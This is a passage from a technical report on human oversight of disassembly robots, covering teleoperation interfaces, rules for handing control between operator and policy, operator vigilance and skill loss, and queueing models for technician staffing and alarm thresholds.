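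The display affects how well a remote technician can judge the case. *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) studied operators who had to find items a warehouse robot had scattered, discard the damaged ones and pack the rest. Mixed reality, which combines virtual objects with a view of real surroundings, worked better than a fully virtual scene. But an ordinary screen may be better for long sessions. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of robot data collection, reports that operators worked for about 62 minutes at a screen before discomfort set in, and 19 minutes in virtual reality.

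### Five forms of help

The smallest form of help that solves the problem is usually best. On unit A, the technician only has to confirm that the new label is harmless. On unit D, marking the centre of the screw head on the camera image may be enough for the robot to try again.

*Digital twin and extended reality for teleoperation* (Kaarlela, Salo and Outeiro, 2025) describes a point-and-click system for electric-car batteries. The operator clicks on a screw in a virtual copy of the battery, and the robot moves the right tool into position and runs an unscrewing program. Thirty volunteers tried the virtual interface without controlling a physical robot, and 63% of survey respondents agreed that the interface was easy to use. Engineers spent 32 hours building the model of that one battery, and a model of the original design would not include glue added later.

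Marking a target saves effort but not always time. In *JOIN* (2026), a robot chose a grasp, and the operator corrected it and then finished the task. This succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while full teleoperation by an expert succeeded in all 20 and was faster on every task. In *Sampling-Based Grasp and Collision Prediction for Assisted Teleoperation* (2025), the operator indicated a rough grasp and the robot worked out the details. Grasping became more reliable, and novices liked the help, but the robot's pauses bothered experienced operators.

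A technician can also choose the next step and leave the movements to the robot. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system in which the operator names the part to remove in plain language. The software lists the steps in a workable order, and the operator checks the list before pressing "Go". On unit B, the technician could tell the robot to change the bit. Such instructions help only if the robot can carry them out. In the rubbish-collection study, some participants typed advice when they should have taken the controls, which may be one reason the harder items went badly.

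When instructions are not enough, the technician has to do the work, remotely or by hand. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared remote and manual work on ten household tasks, with 40 trials per method. One task was to open a cardboard box, take out a tape measure and measure the opening. It took 23 seconds by hand and 144 to 252 seconds across four remote interfaces.

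None of these studies compares all five forms on the same job. In the table, the times for the first three forms are rough estimates, and the other two come from the battery study described next.

| Form of help | Time | Skill needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a label | A few seconds | Knowing the product's normal variations | Approval without a proper look |
| Marking a grasp or screw | Under half a minute | Reading the camera image | The tool still misses the marked point |
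| Choosing the next step | Up to a minute | Knowing how the product comes apart | A method that damages this unit |
| Teleoperation | 31 to 47 s per bolt loosened | Practice with the controls | Too much force, applied too late to correct |
| Work by hand | About 12 s per screw, plus entry and lockout | The technician's ordinary trade skills | Injury |

### Taking a battery apart by teleoperation

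Hathaway, Shaarawy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reuse and Recycling of Lithium-ion Batteries*, tested teleoperation on a stack of modules from a 2011 Nissan Leaf battery. The operators saw the work only through two fixed cameras and used two interfaces. One was a small handheld arm that returned a tenth of the contact force. The other was a full-size robot arm identical to the one at the battery. The arm at the battery copied the joint angles of the operator's arm, and the operator felt the contact forces at full strength.

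Four expert operators trained for ten minutes on each task. Each task had five trials, and the team chose an operator at random for each trial. A trial counted as a failure if the first attempt failed.

| Task | Small handheld arm | Identical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening four bolts | 95%, 188 s | 85%, 124 s |
| Picking out eight loosened fasteners | 63%, 713 s | 50%, 410 s |
| Removing the cover plate | 100%, 101 s | 100%, 70 s |
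| Moving two modules with a suction gripper | 90%, 179 s | 60%, 77 s |
| Cutting along a marked line | 60%, 122 s | 80%, 95 s |

A whole stack of four modules took 25.8 minutes on average with the handheld arm and 14.7 minutes with the identical arm. The faster interface was less reliable on three of the five tasks, so the slower one may suit work in which a first mistake is expensive. Some of the differences rest on very few trials. Each interface was tested on only five cuts, so success rates of 60% and 80% differ by one successful cut. The team also cut cardboard instead of battery material and did not test separating glue, which is one of its listed steps for taking the pack apart.

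*Towards reuse and recycling of lithium-ion batteries*, the published version of the study, reports that in the two fastener tasks, operators spent roughly half to two-thirds of their time aligning the tool once it was within 5 cm of its target. When they picked out loosened fasteners, 17% of attempts with the handheld arm and 30% with the identical arm failed because of misalignment. One way to shorten the alignment is to have the robot do it. In *KUKAloha* (2026), a person steers a construction robot roughly into place, then the system disconnects the controls and the robot aligns itself using visual markers. A returned product has no such markers, so a disassembly robot would have to find the screw head itself.

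Loosening a bolt remotely took 47 seconds with the handheld arm and 31 seconds with the identical arm. Hathaway and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 seconds for unscrewing by hand. If entry and lockout take five minutes, as in the earlier example, teleoperation is quicker for up to 15 screws with the identical arm and up to eight with the handheld arm. For one or two stubborn screws, remote work saves time and avoids an entry. The comparison leaves out failed attempts and assumes the robot has a suitable tool. A glued lid may need a thin heated blade that the arm does not carry, in which case someone has to go in.

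### Delay and the lack of touch

With too much delay, a remote operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened and has to stop, wait and correct it. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds. It warns that a filter that smooths the operator's movements can add more than 200 milliseconds of lag, even if it takes under a millisecond to compute. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot lost accuracy as the delay grew. They slowed down to compensate, but only up to a delay of about 400 milliseconds.

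At the speed and stiffness used to lift unit C's lid, a 100-millisecond delay lets the arm move another 2 mm and adds 10 N to the pull before the technician's correction takes effect. A 400-millisecond delay adds 40 N, enough to crack the lid, and the technician's reaction time adds further delay. The force limit therefore has to run on the robot's controller and stay active while a person is steering.

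An arm that yields to contact also helps. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, such an arm succeeded in every trial of the constrained and contact-heavy tasks, while a stiff arm succeeded in 80% to 87%. The yielding arm's peak contact force was 55% to 71% lower.

A broken connection is harder to handle. Zhang, Liu and Li (2026), in *TEAR*, built a system that switches control between a remote operator and a policy on the robot, depending on the state of the connection and the progress of the task. The operator controlled only 20% to 27% of the steps, but the system succeeded almost as often as constant teleoperation, and its success rate was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than that of the policy alone. Each method had ten runs in simulation and ten on a physical arm, all on simple pick-and-place tasks.

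Two details of this design would be dangerous on unit C. On the physical robot, a command expires after half a second without an update. The arm then holds its last target position, so it would keep pulling on a glued lid. The system can also pass control to the policy when the connection fails. That makes sense if the policy was doing well, but the technician took over unit C because the policy could not continue. After a lost connection, the arm should release its pull and stop.

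Force feedback matters more for some jobs than for others. Zhou and colleagues found that interfaces without it often triggered emergency stops because the robot hit things too hard. In the battery study, though, contact forces during bolt picking were similar whether operators felt a tenth of the force or all of it, which suggests that the direction of the force was the useful part. In cutting, by contrast, failures with the handheld arm were shallow cuts or excessive force.

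Freeing a glued lid is probably more like cutting. The handheld arm can return at most 3.3 N. At one-tenth scale, it reaches that limit when the robot pulls with 33 N, so the technician can't feel the pull rise from there to the 40 N that cracks the lid. Full-strength feedback would make the difference noticeable, but it tires the technician and exposes them to the full contact forces.

### When both sides issue commands

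While the technician steers, the policy may still be proposing movements. The clearest rule is that only one source controls the arm at a time. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) runs the policy and the operator's controls in parallel but sends only one set of commands to the arm, and the operator chooses which.

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) let the operator take over by touching the controls. The operator then controls both arms, the torso, the wheeled base and the grippers together, and the system blocks the policy's commands. Touch and release have different detection thresholds, and a short delay follows release, so a brief slip of the finger does not return control to the policy. When the operator lets go, the policy plans again from the corrected position. This is convenient in a laboratory, but on unit C a technician who let go to study the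 screen would restart the policy. A factory should require a separate command for the handback.

Taking over can be hazardous because the arm may jump to match the controls. If the controls are 30 mm to the left of the arm's actual position and the arm copies them exactly, it jumps 30 mm as soon as the technician takes over. One solution is motorised controls that follow the robot while the policy is running, as in I3L and *HACTS* (2025). Another, which *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses for a robot hand, is to set the first command to the robot's current pose and then add only the operator's movement since the takeover.

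In shared control, the policy and the technician both influence the movement. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers full takeover for large recoveries and a shared mode in which the policy leads and the technician makes local corrections. Weights determine how much authority each has, which can be hazardous when their commands conflict. Suppose a system takes a weighted average of the two commands, with 70% for the technician and 30% for the policy. If the policy commands a 10 mm lift and the technician commands none, the arm tries to lift 3 mm and pulls on the glued lid with 15 N.

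Sharing control works better when the robot's plan is mostly right. *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2024) applied it to sanding aircraft parts. When the shape of the job was not known in advance, the worker marked the area on a camera image. The robot then followed its planned motion x_n while the worker added a correction δx, such as more pressure or a different tilt, making the final command x_n + δx.

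Zhou and colleagues leave every decision to the operator but make the controls harder to move in directions that a learned model associates with failure. With this guidance, operators opened the box successfully in 39 of 40 trials, compared with 30 to 34 for the other remote interfaces. The model learned from 500 runs of the same ten tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may become less reliable when tools or materials change. On unit C, a model trained on loose lids might nudge the technician towards the ordinary lift. Giving the technician exclusive control, with the force limit still active, is safer when the policy has already failed to handle a case.

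### Why the handback needs its own test

Suppose the technician takes over when the score rises above 8 and the policy resumes when it falls below 8. The technician frees one side of the lid, the score falls to 7.9, and the policy starts to pull. The other side is still stuck, so the score rises to 8.1 and control returns to the technician. Control can switch back and forth many times, and each switch may move the arm while the technician is steering a blade. Setting a lower threshold for the handback, say 5, would prevent this, as would requiring several checks in a row to agree.

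The two tests also need different comparisons. While the policy is in control, the task advances step by step, so the monitor should compare new observations with the next part of the same step. A technician may finish the step or undo an earlier one, so after the intervention the monitor has to compare new observations with the whole task.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a system with both features for a two-armed robot. The system stores short stretches of the successful runs on which the policy trained. Each entry pairs images from three cameras with the 40 movements that followed. During a run, the monitor looks for stored images similar to the current ones in every camera view, then compares the policy's proposed movements with those in the closest entries. It scores how familiar the scene looks and how far the proposed movements differ from what worked before. The arm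 with the worse match determines both scores.

While the policy is in control, the search covers only the next stretch of up to 16 similar runs. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps making proposals in the background, and the search covers all the stored runs.

Tang and Zhi set separate thresholds for passing control to the technician and for returning it, using six successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. A check counts against the policy if image similarity is in the lowest 5% of calibration values or the difference in movement is in the highest 5%. To regain control, the policy has to avoid the worst 30% on both measures. In either direction, two checks in a row must agree before control switches. The percentages apply to single checks, so they do not limit the false-alarm rate of a whole run in the way described earlier.

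The operator's controls are a pair of motorised arms that receive the same commands as the robot, so they are already in position when the operator takes over.

Tang and Zhi tested the handovers on a task in which the robot opens the lid of a box. They moved the box 5 cm in ten runs, which made the policy fail, and left it in place in ten others. AutoIntervene made every necessary handover and handback and no unnecessary ones. The lack of false alarms in the ten undisturbed runs is encouraging, but even a system that raises a false alarm in 26% of such runs would complete ten without one about one time in twenty.

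Two earlier methods did much worse. LazyDAgger, which measures disagreement between the policy and the operator, made 40% of the necessary handovers and never returned control, because policy and operator disagreed throughout the recovery. RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold to hand over control and to return it. It made 80% of the necessary handovers, but only 16% of its handovers were necessary, and it interrupted nine of the ten undisturbed runs. Requiring a longer calm period before returning control mainly delayed the next switch of control. Tang and Zhi adapted both methods to their robot and set the thresholds by the published rules, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

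With the image score removed, the monitor missed every displaced box. When the movement score was removed instead, the monitor still made 90% of the necessary handovers, but only 56% of its handbacks were valid, because the scene could look normal before the policy could act correctly in it.

The main experiment measured how well the policy worked alone after retraining on the operator's corrections. The first seven tasks had two rounds of corrections and the last two had three. Each result is based on 25 unassisted runs.

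| Task | First policy | AutoIntervene | Manual switching | Extra full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg disassembly | 16% | 72% | 56% | 60% |
| Potato transfer | 44% | 76% | 80% | 64% |
| Towel folding | 56% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Towel bagging | 24% | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Lidded box packing | 8% | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| Plant sorting | 24% | 72% | 56% | 32% |
| Towel box packing | 44% | 84% | 60% | 68% |
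| Two-towel box packing | 28% | 88% | Not tested | 52% |
| Towels-and-cable bagging | 8% | 48% | Not tested | 28% |

On the first seven tasks, success averaged 80% with AutoIntervene and 69% when the operator chose when to switch. The operator controlled the robot for an average of 123 seconds per task with AutoIntervene and 180 seconds with manual switching. Tang and Zhi attribute part of the difference to people keeping control after the problem was over.

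That caution matters more in disassembly than in the laboratory. AutoIntervene checks 30 times a second while the operator is in control, so two agreeing checks can return control in less than a tenth of a second. Its monitor compares images and movements but not forces. A lid still glued at one corner can look ready to lift, and the policy would propose the usual lift, so both scores could pass.

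When control passes in the other direction, the policy-side checks run five times a second. Two checks can take 0.4 seconds, in which the arm moves 8 mm and cracks the lid, so the force limit has to act first here too.

On unit C, the scores could show that the policy is ready, but the technician should decide when to hand back control. The robot would then repeat its slow test pull with the same 15 N limit. If the lid comes free and the force settles at about 2 N, the policy can continue. If the force reaches the limit again, the arm should release its pull and return the case to the same technician, with the second force curve added to the record.

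## Attention, staffing and output when one technician serves several robots

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this gives operators the rare and difficult cases while removing the daily practice that prepared them for such cases.

Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may therefore perform like an inexperienced one when a fault occurs, which is when the work needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

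On the battery line, a technician who used to open 250 units a shift might now deal with five real failures. Freeing a glued lid takes a fine sense of force, which is harder to judge for someone who no longer lifts ordinary lids for comparison. New staff may never have developed that sense. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual work, and that later generations would lack those skills.

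One of Bainbridge's remedies is to let operators work by hand for a short period in each shift. Twenty minutes of opening ordinary units would take about 4% of an eight-hour shift. Simulators are an alternative, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so they should teach general strategies. Frequent alarms also give operators practice, so Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which raise fewer alarms, may need the most operator training. Not all robot alarms give useful practice, however, since confirming twenty harmless labels a day does little to improve a technician's ability to free a lid.

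Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, with examples from process plants and aircraft. A small field study in factories, *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, supports part of it. Nine operators rated their work much lower for autonomy and problem-solving when working with a robot than when working manually. Five of 15 operators had trouble noticing key elements of the situation. The study did not measure whether operators' manual skills declined.

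*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating human variability mainly as a source of error, because most safety measures depend on people adapting. This applies to disassembly, where the factory calls a technician because the planned procedure has failed, so a script that forbids any departure from it would defeat the purpose of the call.

### Watching and waiting for alerts

A technician who serves several robots can watch their camera feeds or wait for alerts. Both arrangements are common among robot operators, according to *Attune* (2026).

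In experiments that began in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Urging people to concentrate made no difference in Mackworth's tests, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly.

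Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at distinguishing signals from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking. A clearer display could help someone who confuses a slipping bit with a turning screw, but not someone who has looked away.

In studies of automated driving and surveillance, people became worse at detecting events over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites these studies in response to some critics who believe that artificial laboratory tasks cause the decline.

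A recent aviation experiment found that waiting time had only a small effect on response speed. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge changes that came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The fitted model implies that responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest waits than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed near 90%, and responses did not clearly slow over the session, although participants blinked more as it went on.

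That accuracy figure excludes the changes, about a tenth of the total, to which participants gave no response. On a robot line, these unanswered changes matter most because they correspond to failures that nobody noticed. A technician may also wait half an hour for something to happen, much longer than 92 seconds.

Alerts reduce the need to watch a robot. To test the learned help requests described earlier, Jiang and colleagues asked 20 people to supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while checking its object detections as a second task. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (such as less than 4 cm of movement in 12 seconds), and one with alerts triggered by the learned policy.

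| Type of alert | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts that led to useful help | Reported workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – | 51.5 |
| Fixed rules | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Learned | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

The robot recovered in 14 seconds on average after a fixed-rule alert and 11 seconds after a learned one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful, even though the learned ones produced better results, so a factory comparing alarm settings should not rely on technicians' opinions alone.

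The operator's experience also matters. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people, and the robot then did not cover significantly more ground than it did alone. Novices' confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 participants, five of them experts, gave usable ratings, but the result is a reason not to take a new technician's confidence as evidence of skill. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

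### Taking over an unfamiliar situation

Someone who has not been controlling a process needs time to understand its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A technician who serves eight robots does not have this preparation time before each call.

The best measurement of this delay in this report comes from simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave half of 204 students software that resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, and the other half software that only highlighted aircraft on converging paths. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to fix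 the missed ones, but fixed a similar share of them.

Participants were also less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. A one-point rise in workload on a ten-point scale reduced the odds by a factor of 1.75, and a one-point rise in fatigue by a factor of 1.4. These links are less certain than the delay, because several results from the team's previous study did not recur.

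Delay is usually less dangerous with a robot arm than with an aircraft, because the arm can stop while the technician reads the case record. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. On unit C, an extra 12 seconds of reading would reduce output slightly and cause no damage once the arm had released its pull. The delay is more serious when a battery is heating up or the robot has failed to raise an alarm.

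### What frequent false alarms do to attention

When real failures are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, as the threshold calculations showed. Technicians may then learn to clear alarms without examining them.

*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) tested a vigilance device that train drivers must operate regularly. Participants in a simulator rarely missed a response, with no meaningful difference between an earlier and a later drive. This was probably because the action had become too automatic to reveal fatigue. Pressing "acknowledge" on a robot alarm could become similarly automatic, so a recorded press would not show that the technician had looked at the robot.

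*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined people overseeing software agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results did not correct their confidence. The numbers are small and the work differed from supervising robots, but the findings suggest that one real failure may sharpen a technician's attention only briefly.

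Working with a robot may also reduce a person's effort on inspection. The editorial *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* describes a study by Cymek and colleagues in which people inspecting alone found more defects on average than people with a robot partner. None of these studies followed technicians through weeks of false alarms, so they cannot show how many alarms a factory's staff will tolerate.

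### Eight robots and one technician

Even a fully attentive technician can deal with only one robot at a time. Engineers can estimate the resulting delays with the machine-repair model, a queueing model in which N machines share one repairer.

Suppose each robot runs for an average time of 1/λ before it calls, and each repair takes 1/μ on average. With n robots stopped, the other N − n produce calls at a total rate of (N − n)λ. In the long run, the number of stopped robots rises from n − 1 to n as often as it falls from n to n − 1, so

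P_n μ = P_(n−1) (N − n + 1)λ,

where P_n is the share of time with n robots stopped. Writing r for λ/μ and applying this equation repeatedly gives

P_n = P_0 × r^n × N!/(N − n)!.

The shares must add up to 1, which determines P_0, the share of time when every robot is running and the technician is free. The technician is busy for the remaining 1 − P_0. Since r is the average repair time divided by the average running time, the average number of running robots is (1 − P_0)/r.

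Take eight robots that each call once per 30 minutes of running, with three-minute repairs. Then r is 0.1, and

1/P_0 = 1 + 0.8 + 0.56 + 0.336 + … = 2.956.

The probability that the technician is idle, P_0, is therefore 34%, so the technician is busy 66% of the time. An average of 6.6 robots are running, so about 83% of robot time is productive. If no robot ever had to wait for the technician, that figure would be 30/33, or 91%.

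Robots have to wait even though the technician is free a third of the time, because calls arrive irregularly. About 59% of calls come when the technician is already busy. The average wait over all calls is 3.3 minutes, slightly longer than the repair.

If each robot calls twice as often, once per 15 minutes of running, productive time falls to about 58%. The technician is then busy 93% of the time, and the average wait rises to 7.8 minutes. Without waiting, productive time would be 83%, so most of the lost time is spent waiting for the technician.

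Adding robots has a similar effect. With the original 30-minute and three-minute averages, one technician cannot keep more than ten robots running, however many the factory has.

| Robots per technician | Average number running | Productive time | Technician busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 88% | 35% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 83% | 66% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 73% | 88% |
| 16 | 9.8 | 61% | 98% |

The four robots added between 12 and 16 increase output by about as much as one robot that never stops.

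The model assumes that running times and repair times follow exponential distributions. A robot that has run for 25 minutes is then no more likely to call in the next minute than one that has just restarted, and one repair in 20 takes more than nine minutes. The queue would be shorter if repair times varied less. The model also assumes that the robots are alike, that the technician has no breaks or other duties, and that robots call independently. A new lamp that raises every monitor's score, or a delivery of units with glued lids, would make many robots call at once and lengthen the waits.

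When the factory plans staffing, repair time should include everything the technician does before the robot can restart. If each call also required a five-minute lockout, the average repair time would be eight minutes and productive time would fall from 83% to 46%.

### A second technician or a shared remote team

The same model can include several technicians who answer calls from any robot. All these examples use three-minute repairs.

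| Arrangement | Running time between calls | Productive time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 robots, 1 technician | 30 min | 83% | 3.3 min |
| 8 robots, 2 technicians | 30 min | 90% | 0.3 min |
| 8 robots, 1 technician | 15 min | 58% | 7.8 min |
| 8 robots, 2 technicians | 15 min | 79% | 0.9 min |
| 16 robots, 2 shared technicians | 30 min | 87% | 1.7 min |
| 32 robots, 4 shared technicians | 30 min | 89% | 0.8 min |

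A second technician adds the output of about 0.6 robots when calls are 30 minutes apart and 1.7 robots when they are 15 minutes apart. Halving the calls would help the busier line more than a second technician would, because one technician could then achieve 83%, compared with 79% for two at the higher call rate. If many calls are false alarms, improving the monitor may be cheaper than hiring. Jiang and colleagues measured a cut in calls from 17.0 to 10.7, and a cut that large would raise the busier line from 58% to about 76% with one technician.

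Sharing staff between lines also reduces waiting, since one technician can help when the other is busy. Two technicians who share 16 robots keep them productive 87% of the time, compared with 83% if each looks after eight. A remote team can pool calls from several factories, but the advantage disappears if working remotely lengthens the average repair from 3 to 3.5 minutes.

Remote help can be much slower than help from someone beside the robot. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested 20 people in pairs, with one person beside a nursing robot and the other at a remote screen. Both solved number puzzles until the robot needed help collecting medicines. When software assigned failures at random, local operators resolved 99% of theirs within the time limit and remote operators resolved 40.5%.

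The researchers then assigned each failure using estimates of each person's abilities, their past speed and their share of the work so far. The remote success rate rose to 55%, and the pair's rate rose from 69% to 85%. The robot spent 258 seconds waiting for the operators to resolve failures, down from 313, and they solved as many puzzles as before. On the battery line, the same approach would send an unfamiliar label to the remote team and a glued lid to someone on site. But the method relies on a fixed list of failure types with known requirements, and the robot cannot always identify why a lid is stuck.

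Fatigue also limits a remote team. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) kept its test of manual recovery by teleoperation to 20 trials, partly because fatigue would have affected the results. Each technician in the shared 16-robot example would answer about 14 calls an hour and reach 20 calls in less than an hour and a half.

### Letting robots work while a case waits

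A factory can also avoid some of the waiting by letting the robot set problem units aside. Plus One Robotics, which makes vision software for parcel-handling robots, built such a system for the carrier DHL. When a robot picks up two parcels by mistake, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin, according to the company's chief executive in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. The robot keeps picking while an employee sorts out the parcels.

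On the battery line, the arm could release unit C, send it to a rack and start the next unit. The technician could then free several lids in one visit without keeping any robot idle. The rack must have enough space, and a battery that is heating up cannot go on it. Units A and B could go to the rack before the arm touches them.

In a model of hospital delivery robots, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) found that a simple rule based on staff availability halved both the calls to staff and the time robots spent waiting for them. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) has each robot weigh joining the queue against the risk of trying to solve the problem alone. Letting a robot try alone is dangerous on unit C, where it could pull harder. When the queue is long, a disassembly robot should set the unit aside or wait.

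### Intervention rates in factories and warehouses

Companies publish few of the figures needed to plan staffing. Plus One's figures are among the most specific, but they come from interviews with its managers and describe parcel handling rather than disassembly. Its chief executive told Robotics 24/7 that a remote intervention, in which a supervisor tells the robot which parcel to pick next, usually takes about six seconds. The robots make at least 25 picks a minute.

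The queueing model depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time, so a six-second repair after every minute of running gives the same 83% as a three-minute repair after 30 minutes. Eight parcel robots could therefore ask for help on one pick in 25 and still share one supervisor. A battery robot whose repairs take three minutes has to run far longer between repairs. Plus One's chief executive said that shorter interventions or fewer requests would let each supervisor handle more robots, but expected interventions to get little shorter.

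In Robotics & Automation News (2026), the company's vice president of operations, Christina Gomez-Terry, said that designers should plan from the start for at least an hour between human interventions. This is a design goal, not a measured rate. If each robot ran for an hour between calls and each repair took three minutes, eight robots sharing one technician would be productive about 93% of the time.

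Warehouses also need staff on the floor. DC Velocity's *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots* describes employees called "water spiders", who move around the building returning dropped boxes and resetting robots. Repair time should also include their walking time.

Other announcements describe the new jobs but don't quantify the work involved. Popa (2026), in *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*, reports that the companies say staff move to supervising stations, handling exceptions and checking quality, but gives no intervention rate. The recycler SK tes claims that automation, including the detection of batteries left in packaging, makes its e-waste processing more efficient, but Evertiq's *SK tes, EDB use robotics, AI to boost e-waste processing* (2026) gives no figures for the gain or for staffing. The air-conditioner dismantling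 project described earlier gave a more specific labour target.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how long a person had to intervene while a single robot collected training data on four manipulation tasks. Intervention took from 21 of 2,472 seconds (0.85%) to 42 of 1,365 seconds (3.08%), depending on the task. At these rates, ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. According to the paper, these averages do not limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long a robot could wait.

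In a simulation of hospital deliveries, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) found that average interventions rose from 23.8 with one robot to 64.0 with six. The increase was less than sixfold, presumably because the robots shared a limited number of suitable deliveries. On a production line where every robot works all day, calls would rise almost in proportion to the number of robots until waiting for the technician reduced the robots' running time.

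Staffing rules from robot laboratories can be misleading for production lines, because a laboratory may want to keep the person busy. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) recommends at least 1 + R_H/R_T robots, where R_H is the number of task segments a person can complete per minute and R_T is the number each robot prepares per minute. If a person completes five a minute and each robot prepares one, the rule gives six robots, or five if the person works 80% of the time. With that many robots, at least one is nearly always waiting for the person, which is efficient for collecting demonstrations but wastes robot time on a production line.

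A factory should therefore measure how long its own robots run between calls and how long repairs take, including walking and lockout. It should also record the longest waits, since an average can hide a busy hour in which half the robots stand idle.

### When output targets weaken the alarm

Output targets can make a less sensitive monitor look like an improvement. Suppose an hour of productive robot time is worth 20 euros. On the eight-robot line with calls every 15 minutes, a higher threshold that halves the calls raises productive time from 58% to 83%. That adds about 16 robot-hours, or 315 euros, to an eight-hour shift. One extra pierced battery every 13 shifts, at 4,000 euros each, would cancel the gain, but the extra output appears the same day and the pierced battery may not be traced to the higher threshold.

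Clearing alarms unread increases output further. If a technician dismisses each alarm in ten seconds and the robot carries on, productive time reaches about 99%. In the earlier example with a 2% failure rate, more than four in five alarms were false, so the technician would usually be right to dismiss them. Each harmless dismissal makes the habit seem more reasonable, and the technician may then dismiss an alarm about a real fault, such as a stuck lid.

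Managers may not see problems in a process or the burden on staff. Gomez-Terry observed that people will cover up a deficiency in a process without asking questions, and that throughput is the one metric everyone cares about in a robot pilot. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* warns that measuring only the staff time robots free up may show relief that staff do not feel.

One safeguard is to prevent anyone judged on output from changing the threshold. Technicians should be able to report that it is too sensitive, but a quality engineer should approve each change after checking its effect on missed failures. The system should record the old and new values and the reason for the change. A temporary change should expire at the end of the shift, so that a response to a short-lived problem does not become the normal setting.

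The factory should also count only undamaged units as output, and report damage found at inspection alongside it. Inspectors need to check some units for which the robot raised no alarm, because otherwise a higher alarm threshold will seem harmless. Time spent on a justified call should not count against the technician, even if the unit turns out to be fine.

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* suggests limiting the number of calls per worker per hour. When calls on a disassembly line reach that limit, the response should be to send units to the rack, slow the line or bring in another technician. The threshold for calling should never rise automatically, since the line may be busy because something has gone wrong.

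Making people read alarms is harder. A form that asks the technician to choose what the image shows is better than a single button, but Bainbridge noted that operators can log readings without noticing what they are. The factory could add a few old cases with known answers to the remote review queue and tell technicians afterwards how they did. Such feedback reduced lapses in Mackworth's experiments. The test cases should not involve deliberate robot faults, because Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the failure rate would make operators distrust the system.

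When a technician is free a third of the time, it would be better to use that time for opening ordinary units by hand than for serving more robots. The manual work keeps up the technician's skills and can stop whenever a robot calls. Moving from eight robots to 12 would increase output by a third without another salary, but the average wait would rise from 3.3 to 7.9 minutes and the technician would have much less time to examine each case.

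## Learning from interventions without losing the alarm

Each time a technician takes over the arm, the system can record how they handle a case the policy could not. Training on these recordings can reduce the number of calls. But it also changes the policy that engineers calibrated the monitor for, so an update can improve the robot's work and make its alarm less reliable.

### Corrections in states the robot reached

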